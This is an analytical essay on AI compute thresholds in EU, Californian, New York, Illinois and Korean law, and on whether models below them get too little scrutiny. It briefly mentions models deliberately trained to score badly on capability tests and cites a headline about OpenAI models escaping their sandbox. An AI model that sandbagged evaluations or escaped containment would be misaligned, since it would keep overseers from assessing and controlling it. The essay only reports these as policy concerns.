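# Do compute thresholds in AI regulation leave uncovered systems under-scrutinised?

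## What compute thresholds are and why critics worry about the models below them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law imposes extra duties on the developer or presumes that the model carries higher risk. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have statutes with compute thresholds. Legislators chose them to single out a small group of very capable general-purpose models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A model is *covered* if a given threshold law's extra duties apply to it and *uncovered* otherwise. Most models are uncovered. Critics argue that a law focused on the most capable models makes the rest look adequately overseen and draws officials' attention away from them. Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter and that other laws deal with uncovered models.

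### Counting the arithmetic

Training a model means exposing it to a large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 chips. In practice it would take two or three times as many, because large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, according to *Estimation*, a methods page from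 Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

For a language model, anyone who knows its size and the amount of its training data can make a good estimate without looking at the chips:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers cut text. The factor of six comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it adds four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the estimate in this form, leaving out some terms that depend on the length of text a model reads at once because they are small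 in large models.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the middle model in Meta's Llama 3 family, takes about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for extra duties, 10^25, and far below the American states' threshold of 10^26. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is nearly four times the EU threshold but only a little over a third of the American one, so the same model can be covered in Europe but not in California.

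In a mixture-of-experts model, a newer design, each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the formula should count only that active fraction. *UberWeb* (2026) includes one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, well over the EU line. Trinity Large has about as many total parameters as Meta's largest model, but training it took roughly a thirtieth of the computation.

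People also disagree about which computation to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even samples the developer discarded. They exclude safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, although the smaller model gains much of the larger one's ability. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the one large initial run, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and happens too often to re-measure. They acknowledge that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Under either method, two models with the same official compute figure can differ considerably in ability.

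Compute estimates are also uncertain. The Commission accepts a developer's figure if it is accurate to within 30 per cent. Outside estimates are less precise, and even Epoch AI's most confident grade has an uncertainty of a factor of three in either direction. For an estimate of 6.3 × 10^24, that gives a range from 2.1 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, which includes the EU threshold. Only the developer may know whether a model near the threshold is above or below it.

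### Where the numbers came from

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required companies to report to the federal government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with its safety test results and the measures protecting it from theft. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions. No model on the market had yet crossed 10^26, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado pointed out in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026). President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

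The drafters had evidently already accepted that a specialised model might be dangerous with far less computation than a general one, so they added a separate threshold for biological models. This approach works only where legislators know in advance which speciality to worry about.

The EU's main threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, in force since August 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a model with systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The European Commission can also designate further models on other criteria. It says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros.

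California's SB 1047, introduced next by Senator Scott Wiener (text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), adopted the 10^26 figure and added the condition that the computation be worth more than $100 million at market prices. At a rental price that Heim and Koessler themselves call optimistic, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so the second condition would have exempted the developer. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures.

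The duties were heavy compared with what came later. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". The bill defined these as mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, crimes of similar scale committed by a model acting with little human oversight, and other comparably serious harms.

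Few people defended the number of operations as a measure of danger. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reported in September 2024 that the people who wrote such rules acknowledged they were an imperfect starting point. (Some critics worried instead about regulating large models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model large enough to be covered.) Heim and Koessler explain that a threshold relies on three correlations: compute with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. None of the three is tight, and they conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk".

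Supporters of compute thresholds favour them mostly for practical reasons. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares small firms. So supporters would use a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which precautions it needs, and most rules on AI would not depend on compute.

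### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI. Small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It would therefore apply strict standards to a large model even when its task was trivial, and exempt a small model from them even when its task was consequential.

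Newsom's message is still the best-known statement of the worry, but it is conjecture. He wrote that the bill "could" mislead the public and that small models "may" become dangerous, but he named no such model and cited no evidence about what the public believed. He also said in the message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so Californian law did not ignore all models below the 10^26 threshold.

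The bill's supporters thought Newsom's veto was the greater risk. In a statement on the California State Senate website, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a dangerous gamble with the public's safety. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that a year later Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, which had been softened after industry pushback. SB 53 keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is if anything more narrowly aimed at the biggest companies than the bill he vetoed. The lighter duties may have changed his mind, but he cannot have regarded false security as a decisive objection to compute thresholds themselves.

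### Four claims inside one worry

Newsom made one claim about public confidence and another about small models, and either could be true without the other. The wider worry includes two more claims, and each of the four needs a different kind of evidence.

The most concrete claim is that thresholds leave a *coverage gap*, meaning a risk that the law aims to address but that comes from a model it does not cover. SB 1047 was about mass casualties and attacks causing half a billion dollars in damage, so its gap would include a small model that gave real help with a biological weapon, but not one that harmed job applicants by discriminating against them. Evidence for the claim would be dangerous-capability tests in which uncovered models do as well as covered ones, or serious incidents traced to uncovered models. It would count against the claim if uncovered models kept failing to show dangerous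 capabilities in such tests, or if regulators reliably used powers such as the Commission's designation to cover the exceptions.

*False reassurance* means that people think uncovered systems are safer or better overseen than they are because a covered tier exists. General overconfidence about AI is not enough to show this, since people might be overconfident without any law. The cleanest test is an experiment that tells only some participants about a threshold law, then asks all of them how much they trust a small model. Higher trust in the informed group would support Newsom's argument. If trust were the same or lower, or if surveys found that hardly anyone had heard of these laws, his argument would be much weaker, at least as a claim about the general public. It could still apply to legislators and corporate buyers, a smaller audience that does read statutes.

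*Attention displacement* is the claim that officials scrutinise uncovered systems less because their effort goes to covered ones. Heim and Koessler list focusing attention on the riskiest models as an advantage of thresholds, so both sides expect some concentration, but they disagree about whether it comes at the expense of everything else. It would be evidence for displacement if bills, staff, investigations or enforcement aimed at uncovered systems fell after a threshold law passed, with no similar drop in comparable places without one. Steady or growing activity would be some evidence against it, but activity might have grown faster without the law. Newsom's dozen bills show that the long fight over SB 1047, a threshold bill, did not stop California from legislating on other AI risks. However, SB 1047 never became law, so it never competed for an agency's budget.

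The last claim is that capability is *unsortable*, meaning that models do not fall into stable tiers. This would be a more basic problem than a line in the wrong place, which legislators can move or replace with a capability threshold, a boundary set by what a model can do in tests. If models that lead on one dangerous skill trail on another, or if a new tool or a little fine-tuning lifts a model from the bottom group to the top, any single line will misplace many of them. A consistent ranking across many different tests, with a visible gap between the top group and the rest, would be evidence against the claim. Maldonado's complaint that models with identical capabilities may face different rules is consistent with either a badly placed line or the lack of any good place to draw one.

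### Under-scrutinised compared with what

Models below a compute threshold are still regulated. The 70-billion-parameter example, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is far above a lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission uses as its main sign that a model is general-purpose, and every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. Other laws don't depend on training compute. Maldonado describes rules on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, in Colorado and Illinois among other places, that apply to how people use a system. Liability and criminal law also apply to models of any size.

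Whether a model below the threshold gets too little scrutiny depends on the comparison. Compared with having no threshold law, this 70-billion-parameter model is under-scrutinised only if the law reduced the oversight it would otherwise have had. The law could do that only through false reassurance or by drawing attention away from the model, because a threshold of 10^25 removes no duties from models below it. The model would almost certainly get more scrutiny under a broader law, one with a lower threshold or with duties tied to use, but that is close to true by definition, and the broader law would have drawbacks of its own. Relative to its actual risk, the model could well be under-scrutinised even if the threshold law had no effect on it, depending on what it can do and who has access to it.

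Critics and defenders often fail to address each other's arguments because they switch between these comparisons. Newsom compared SB 1047 with a framework that would judge every system by its actual risks, whatever its size. His veto instead left small models with the same oversight as before and large ones with less than they would have had under the bill.

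## Theory: how a threshold could lower or raise scrutiny of the models below it

Newsom gave only a few sentences to small models. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), published two months before his veto, made a much fuller argument and called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, whose policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws heavily on her essay. The defence of thresholds comes from an equally small circle. Lennart Heim co-wrote the paper with Koessler and was also a co-author of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025). The two sides agree on many of the facts and disagree mostly about what a threshold is for.

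### Compute, capability and risk

Critics start from the claim that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Hooker points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when the model answers (inference) can all raise a model's ability while adding little or nothing to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime still counts training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. Hooker's comparisons are weaker than they look because most use parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large model trained on little.

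Defenders of compute thresholds accept that small models catch up. But *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that the most capable language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. The first model to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon, if one ever does, will probably be one of the largest. The article therefore proposes setting the threshold just above the best existing models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

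This is a good answer about where a danger first appears, but it doesn't address what happens afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. Each year developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability, so a model well below the threshold this year may match one that was above it two years ago. Transformer acknowledges the problem in a closing note but sets it aside. At best, tests on the largest models give officials warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do, which helps only if somebody acts on it.

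Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Pistillo and colleagues respond by examining the obvious replacement, a threshold based on capability tests. These tests have no agreed standard, and outsiders find the results hard to verify. A developer can also deliberately train a model to score badly. Above all, a model can be tested only once it exists, so its developer cannot know in advance whether the law will apply. These are good reasons to use compute as a first step, but they don't justify setting the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

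Critics also argue that even a perfect measure of capability would be a poor measure of risk. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, when the same wattage can run through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive poses different risks from a similar one that summarises patients' notes. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, gives the example of a simple risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm needed little computing power, but it discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and led to unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides.

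No defender of compute thresholds thinks one would have caught that algorithm. Heim and Koessler would leave discrimination in hiring, education and public services to rules on how people use AI, and would apply copyright and privacy rules to general-purpose models of every size. Transformer concedes that thresholds are poorly suited to addressing racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery. The EU's law comes closest to the layered arrangement these defenders describe. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts that legislators began with rules on risky uses and later added baseline duties for all general-purpose models and additional, stricter ones for the most capable.

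So the second premise is true, but it counts only against a regime that relies on the threshold alone. The remaining objection is van der Geest's fear that the other layers will be missing or neglected because officials are busy with the largest models. That fear is about where officials direct their attention, so facts about compute cannot settle it.

### A filter and what it lets through

The defenders treat a threshold only as a filter that selects models for testing, and the test results determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler would still apply some precautions from the start, such as protecting a model from theft, and drop them if they prove unnecessary. Their general rule is that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties, while burdensome and lasting ones should depend on a more precise measure.

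When a compute threshold decides which models are tested, a false alarm does little harm, because the developer of a harmless large model only has to do some extra testing. Misses are more serious, because dangerous models below the threshold are never tested. Suppose that the threshold catches half of all dangerous models and that the tests then detect 90 per cent of those. Together they find 45 per cent of dangerous models, and even flawless tests would raise that only to 50 per cent. Doctors usually want the first stage of a screening programme to miss very few cases, even if it wrongly flags many healthy people. A threshold that covers only a handful of models raises few false alarms but can miss many dangerous models, so it is safe only if dangerous models below it are rare.

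To miss fewer models, a law can let officials designate individual ones, as the EU's does, or cover any model as capable as those above the threshold, an approach Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge". Legislators can also lower the threshold, but EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the former White House adviser's objection that a federal cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones. Hyperdimensional's 2024 newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that if legislators keep raising the threshold, only the largest companies face any rules, while small ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute, and that if they leave it alone, much of the industry eventually ends up above it.

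The alternatives that critics propose have the same problem. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with an index of several risk measures. Cohere suggests covering models that score in the upper percentiles on regularly updated tests. Both would probably sort models better than a fixed number of operations, but they would still cover a small group and leave most models outside it, so any false reassurance or displaced attention that comes from having a top tier would remain. Only rules that depend on use, or that apply to every model, avoid having a top tier.

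In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the bill's narrowness was the governor's real objection. He argues that a bill that also covered small models would have been more likely to be vetoed. If he is right, California's realistic alternative to a narrow law in 2024 was no law of this kind.

### When reassurance is warranted

People who learn that a law singles out risky systems may well feel safer about the rest, and sometimes they are right to. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are risky, and a screen catches half of the risky ones with no false alarms. It flags 10 systems and leaves 90 unflagged, of which 10 are risky. The chance that an unflagged system is risky is therefore about 11 per cent, down from 20 per cent before the screening.

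Now suppose that the screen measures something unrelated to the harm. It still flags 10 systems, but these are no riskier than average, so 2 of them are risky. Of the other 90, 18 are risky. That is 20 per cent, the same as before the screening, so it would be a mistake to feel reassured about a system because it was not flagged.

Both cases follow from one formula. Let *p* be the share of systems that are risky, *s* the share of risky systems that the screen flags, and *f* the share of safe systems that it flags by mistake. Then

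risk of an unflagged system = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When *s* is larger than *f*, the risk among unflagged systems is below *p*, which justifies some reassurance. When *s* and *f* are equal, the risk is *p*. When *s* is smaller than *f*, unflagged systems are riskier than average. For example, if 20 per cent of all systems were risky, and a screen flagged 5 per cent of the risky ones and 20 per cent of the safe ones, about 23 per cent of the unflagged systems would be risky. A compute threshold could have this effect for a harm that comes mainly from small, specialised systems.

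*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar model for warning labels on false news headlines. A reader starts with some belief that a headline is true, and with rough estimates of how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes. If the reader updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, a headline without a warning becomes more believable whatever the starting values. Co-author David Rand told MIT News that the inference is "perfectly rational", since a missing warning might mean that somebody checked the story and found nothing wrong.

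The analogy is limited because a compute threshold may have nothing to do with the harm a person is worried about. Fact-checkers examine what the reader wants to know, so the absence of a verdict is at least slightly informative.

Compute probably has some bearing on the risk of catastrophic misuse. If the largest models are the likeliest to help with a biological weapon, *s* is larger than *f*, and people are right to worry somewhat less about a small model than about a large one. But how much less they should worry changes over time. Suppose that dangerous capabilities spread until 40 of the 100 systems are risky, while the threshold still catches only the original 10. The risk among the unflagged systems is then 30 in 90, or 33 per cent. That is three times the figure that was correct when the law passed, so anyone still relying on the earlier figure would badly underestimate the risk.

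Discrimination looks more like the unrelated screen. Whether a system treats job applicants or benefit claimants unfairly depends largely on its data and on how an organisation uses it. Compute matters somewhat, since Hooker notes that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and harmful associations. But she adds that this relationship already holds far below 10^25 operations, so a line drawn there does little to separate fair systems from unfair ones. Someone who trusts a small hiring tool more after hearing that the state has passed an AI safety law has no good reason to do so.

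The same law can thus justify reassurance about one harm and mislead people about another, and Newsom's phrase "a false sense of security" covers both. Someone may infer that an uncovered model is less dangerous, which may be correct, or that an official has checked it, which the threshold law gives no reason to believe. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, the effect disappears when fact-checkers also mark true stories as verified, because a missing label no longer hints at approval. A legislature could similarly counter the second belief by requiring uncovered systems to carry a notice that nobody has assessed them under the threshold law.

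### Where the review-days go

Regulators have limited time. Hooker points to a severe shortage of technical staff in government, and Cohere fears that companies' safety teams will have to set aside bias and misinformation to work on risks it regards as hypothetical. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, expect a threshold to reduce regulators' workload by filtering out models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Transformer estimates that testing every model instead of using thresholds would mean running thousands of pointless evaluations.

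These claims use different baselines. A threshold saves a lot of work compared with testing every model in depth, but it may take time away from most models compared with a light review of all of them. Suppose a regulator has 100 review-days a year and 50 models to review, or 2 days each. A threshold law then requires 12 days of review for each of 5 covered models. That uses 60 days and leaves 40 for the other 45 models, or about 0.9 days each. Scrutiny of those models has fallen by more than half, although the law removed none of the duties that applied to them. If the law also raises the regulator's capacity to 150 days, 90 days remain for the other 45 models, which still get 2 days each.

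| Situation | Total review-days | Covered models | Days per covered model | Days per uncovered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold law | 100 | 0 | n/a | 2.0 |
| Law with no new money | 100 | 5 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Law with 50 extra days | 150 | 5 | 12 | 2.0 |
| The same, after more models cross the line | 150 | 10 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Law with no new money, where developers do the testing | 100 | 5 | 1 | 2.1 |

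Uncovered models lose review time unless the new resources provide at least as much as the extra time that covered models receive, which here is 5 models times 10 additional days, or 50 days. Any review time beyond that can go to the uncovered models. More money may not be enough, since the agency also has to find people to hire.

The last two rows change the number of covered models and the time the regulator spends on each. Heim and Koessler expect a fixed threshold to cover more models as computation gets cheaper. If the number of covered models doubles and the budget stays the same, the uncovered ones get even less time than they had under the law with no new money. But threshold laws place much of the work on developers, who must test their own models and report the results. If the regulator can read a developer's report in one day, less than the old light review took, the law frees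 time for everything else.

The example assumes that one agency is responsible for everything, which is often untrue. Officials who enforce employment law wouldn't be testing whether language models can help with weapons anyway, so giving an AI office a new duty doesn't take time away from their work. Legislators do have limited time for all bills, but their interest in a subject can grow. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and a debate about large models may well lead people to think about small ones.

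A fall in scrutiny of uncovered models can be justified if the 5 covered models carry most of the risk, because moving days to them could prevent more harm than it allows. The move is wasteful if an extra day on an uncovered model would have found more than the twelfth day on a covered one. To judge this, regulators would need to know roughly how much they find per day in each group, as well as how many days they spend.

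### Staying just below the line

A threshold also gives developers a reason to avoid it. Consider one that plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations in Europe. By cutting a tenth of the computation, it can slip under the EU's line and give up very little performance. A developer planning 5 × 10^25 would have to give up four-fifths, and would almost certainly rather comply. The incentive therefore bites mostly on models close to the line, and it grows with the burden of the duties above it. (Banks and other firms face size thresholds too, and economists have measured how tightly they cluster beneath them.)

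Hyperdimensional argues that compute is an especially bad thing to regulate with a threshold. American law applies stricter rules to banks above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow, which counteracts the incentive to stay below the threshold. Compute is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to circumvent. With a given design and training method, using less compute produces a less capable model, so a developer who stays below the threshold to avoid regulation also gets a less risky model. When a better method achieves the same capability with less compute, they regard that as ordinary technical progress. Hyperdimensional would be unlikely to dispute this description. But a capable model below the threshold is uncovered whether its developer wanted to avoid the law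 or save money.

It is more worrying when a developer gets under the threshold without giving up much capability. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and using unusually large amounts of computation when the model answers. Pistillo and colleagues mention others, including combining the outputs of several models that are each below the threshold, or moving the work to a country with looser rules. Cohere thought that developers might limit the biological data in a model to avoid the lower American threshold for biological models. Careful drafting can close some of these routes, for instance by counting the computation used for fine-tuning. Outright concealment seems less likely. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model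 and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of being caught.

### How rules for large models can reach small ones

The mechanisms so far mostly reduce scrutiny of uncovered models, but others can increase it. Many small AI products are adapted from a large model, and making that model safer can make them safer too. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse this as a game between a generalist, who builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, who adapts it for a particular use. The generalist invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds to it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

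In the simplest version, with all costs and revenues set to one and the revenue split equally, each side contributes 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. If a regulator requires the generalist to reach 0.3, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25. The product, which the rule does not cover, therefore gains the full 0.05 and reaches 0.55. In a richer example with three specialists, where the players also care about performance, regulating the generalist alone raises safety slightly in all three fields.

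A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe. Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.5 the product would have reached anyway. The generalist can then stop investing in safety, because the specialist must meet the standard regardless. The specialist does all the safety work, earns almost nothing, and stops at 0.49. This matters for Newsom's preferred approach of judging systems by how people use them, because rules on use apply to specialists. Laufer and colleagues get the best results when standards apply to both parties. They also warn that regulating the generalist alone may give specialists a "free pass" to build risky products.

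A compute threshold resembles a rule on generalists, but only loosely. The game assumes that a specialist can only add to the original model's safety. If a specialist can remove the model's safeguards, the adapted model may lose the benefit. A small model trained from scratch inherits no safeguards from a covered one.

Knowledge can also reach those independent models through shared testing methods. Pistillo and colleagues say there is no standard way to test for dangerous capabilities. If duties on covered models lead to better tests and more people trained to run them, regulators and small developers can use the same tests elsewhere at much lower cost. In the review-day example, the uncovered models were left with 0.9 days each instead of 2. Better methods would make up for this if they let a reviewer do about 2.25 times as much in a day. That could happen with automated tests that anyone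 may use, but it is much less likely if companies keep their methods secret or if the tests suit only the largest models.

Theory can show that all these effects are possible and when each would dominate. Their size depends on empirical facts that theory cannot provide: how well compute predicts a particular harm, how many working days a new law funds, how many developers are close enough to the threshold to avoid it by staying below, and how many small models are derived from covered ones. Under different plausible assumptions, the same threshold can halve the scrutiny of uncovered models or slightly increase it.

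## What the laws require above and below the threshold

Laws that use compute thresholds differ more in what they require of models below the threshold than of models above it. The EU and South Korea each set a threshold within a broad AI law that also regulates risky uses. California, New York and Illinois passed separate statutes on frontier models and left everything else to other legislation. In those three states, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a *frontier developer* and has some duties. It has more if it is a *large frontier developer*, with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

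| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Duties above | Duties below | Power to add or remove models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties for general-purpose models; rules for high-risk uses | Commission can designate models, accept rebuttals and change the threshold |
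| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | All: basic report on each model, incident reports. Large: also a safety framework and risk assessments | None; some voluntary incident reports | Legislature only, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act (amended) | More than 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | As in California; large developers also register and pay for oversight | None | No express power; yearly recommendations from 2028 |
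| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | As in New York; large developers also hire an independent auditor | None; some voluntary incident reports | No express power; yearly recommendations from 2029 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus two further conditions | None | Manage risks throughout the model's life, respond to incidents, report to the ministry | Rules for high-impact uses and labels on AI-generated content | Government can change the figure by decree |

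California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, and South Korea's since January 22. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois requires large developers to register from the same day, but they don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor until 2028.

### The European layers

The AI Act's lowest tier of model duties applies to all general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a model must normally exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold and be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. Article 53 requires its provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases the model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, is exempt from the first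 two duties. None of the four duties requires the provider to test for dangerous capabilities.

That duty begins at the next layer, where models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires it to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Maldonado notes in an article for the Center for Data Innovation that the EU's code of practice confines systemic risk to four areas: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

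A provider can rebut the presumption by giving the Commission evidence that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. In practice, the provider would try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the upper tier.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for the upper tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months.

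This power addresses much of the criticism that small models escape, but it has a limit. To designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the upper tier, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Maldonado praises that approach because it keeps the category small as technology improves. It suits a law meant to cover the most advanced models, but a dangerous capability remains dangerous after newer models overtake the one that has it. Suppose a model in 2026 can give real help with a biological weapon, and by 2028 a much smaller model can do the same while the leading models have moved far ahead. The smaller model would be just as dangerous, but the Commission would find it harder to show that its capabilities are equivalent to those of the leading models and might have to rely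 on its impact instead.

The Commission can also amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or member states can block. The Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold.

A separate set of rules depends on what a system is used for. AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring or critical infrastructure can be high-risk however little computation went into it, and its provider must manage risks, check its data and allow for human oversight. These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. A week earlier, the EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry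 trade body.

Meanwhile, the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to a briefing on the legal site Mondaq, the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For at least sixteen months after that date, the EU can fine the maker of a very large model for neglecting its duties under the Act, while the main duties on a small hiring system won't yet apply. The threshold didn't cause that delay. The omnibus also tightened some rules by banning AI systems, whatever the size of the model, that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans start on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

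### Compute and revenue in the American states

The three American statutes share most of their wording. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives every frontier developer a short list of duties. A developer that releases a frontier model must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages supported, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

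The duties that deal most directly with dangerous capabilities apply only to large frontier developers, those that meet both the compute and the revenue test. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they look for such capabilities, what they do when they find them and how they protect their models from theft. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A smaller frontier developer, which meets only the compute test, can comply by publishing what amounts to a product sheet.

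New York copied most of this. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's guide to the March amendments, lists the main differences: New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, has no special protection for whistleblowers, and makes large developers register and pay for the office that oversees them. Illinois also charges large developers for oversight. These fees are relevant to the earlier worry about limited review time, because a regulator that collects them has less need to take staff away from other work.

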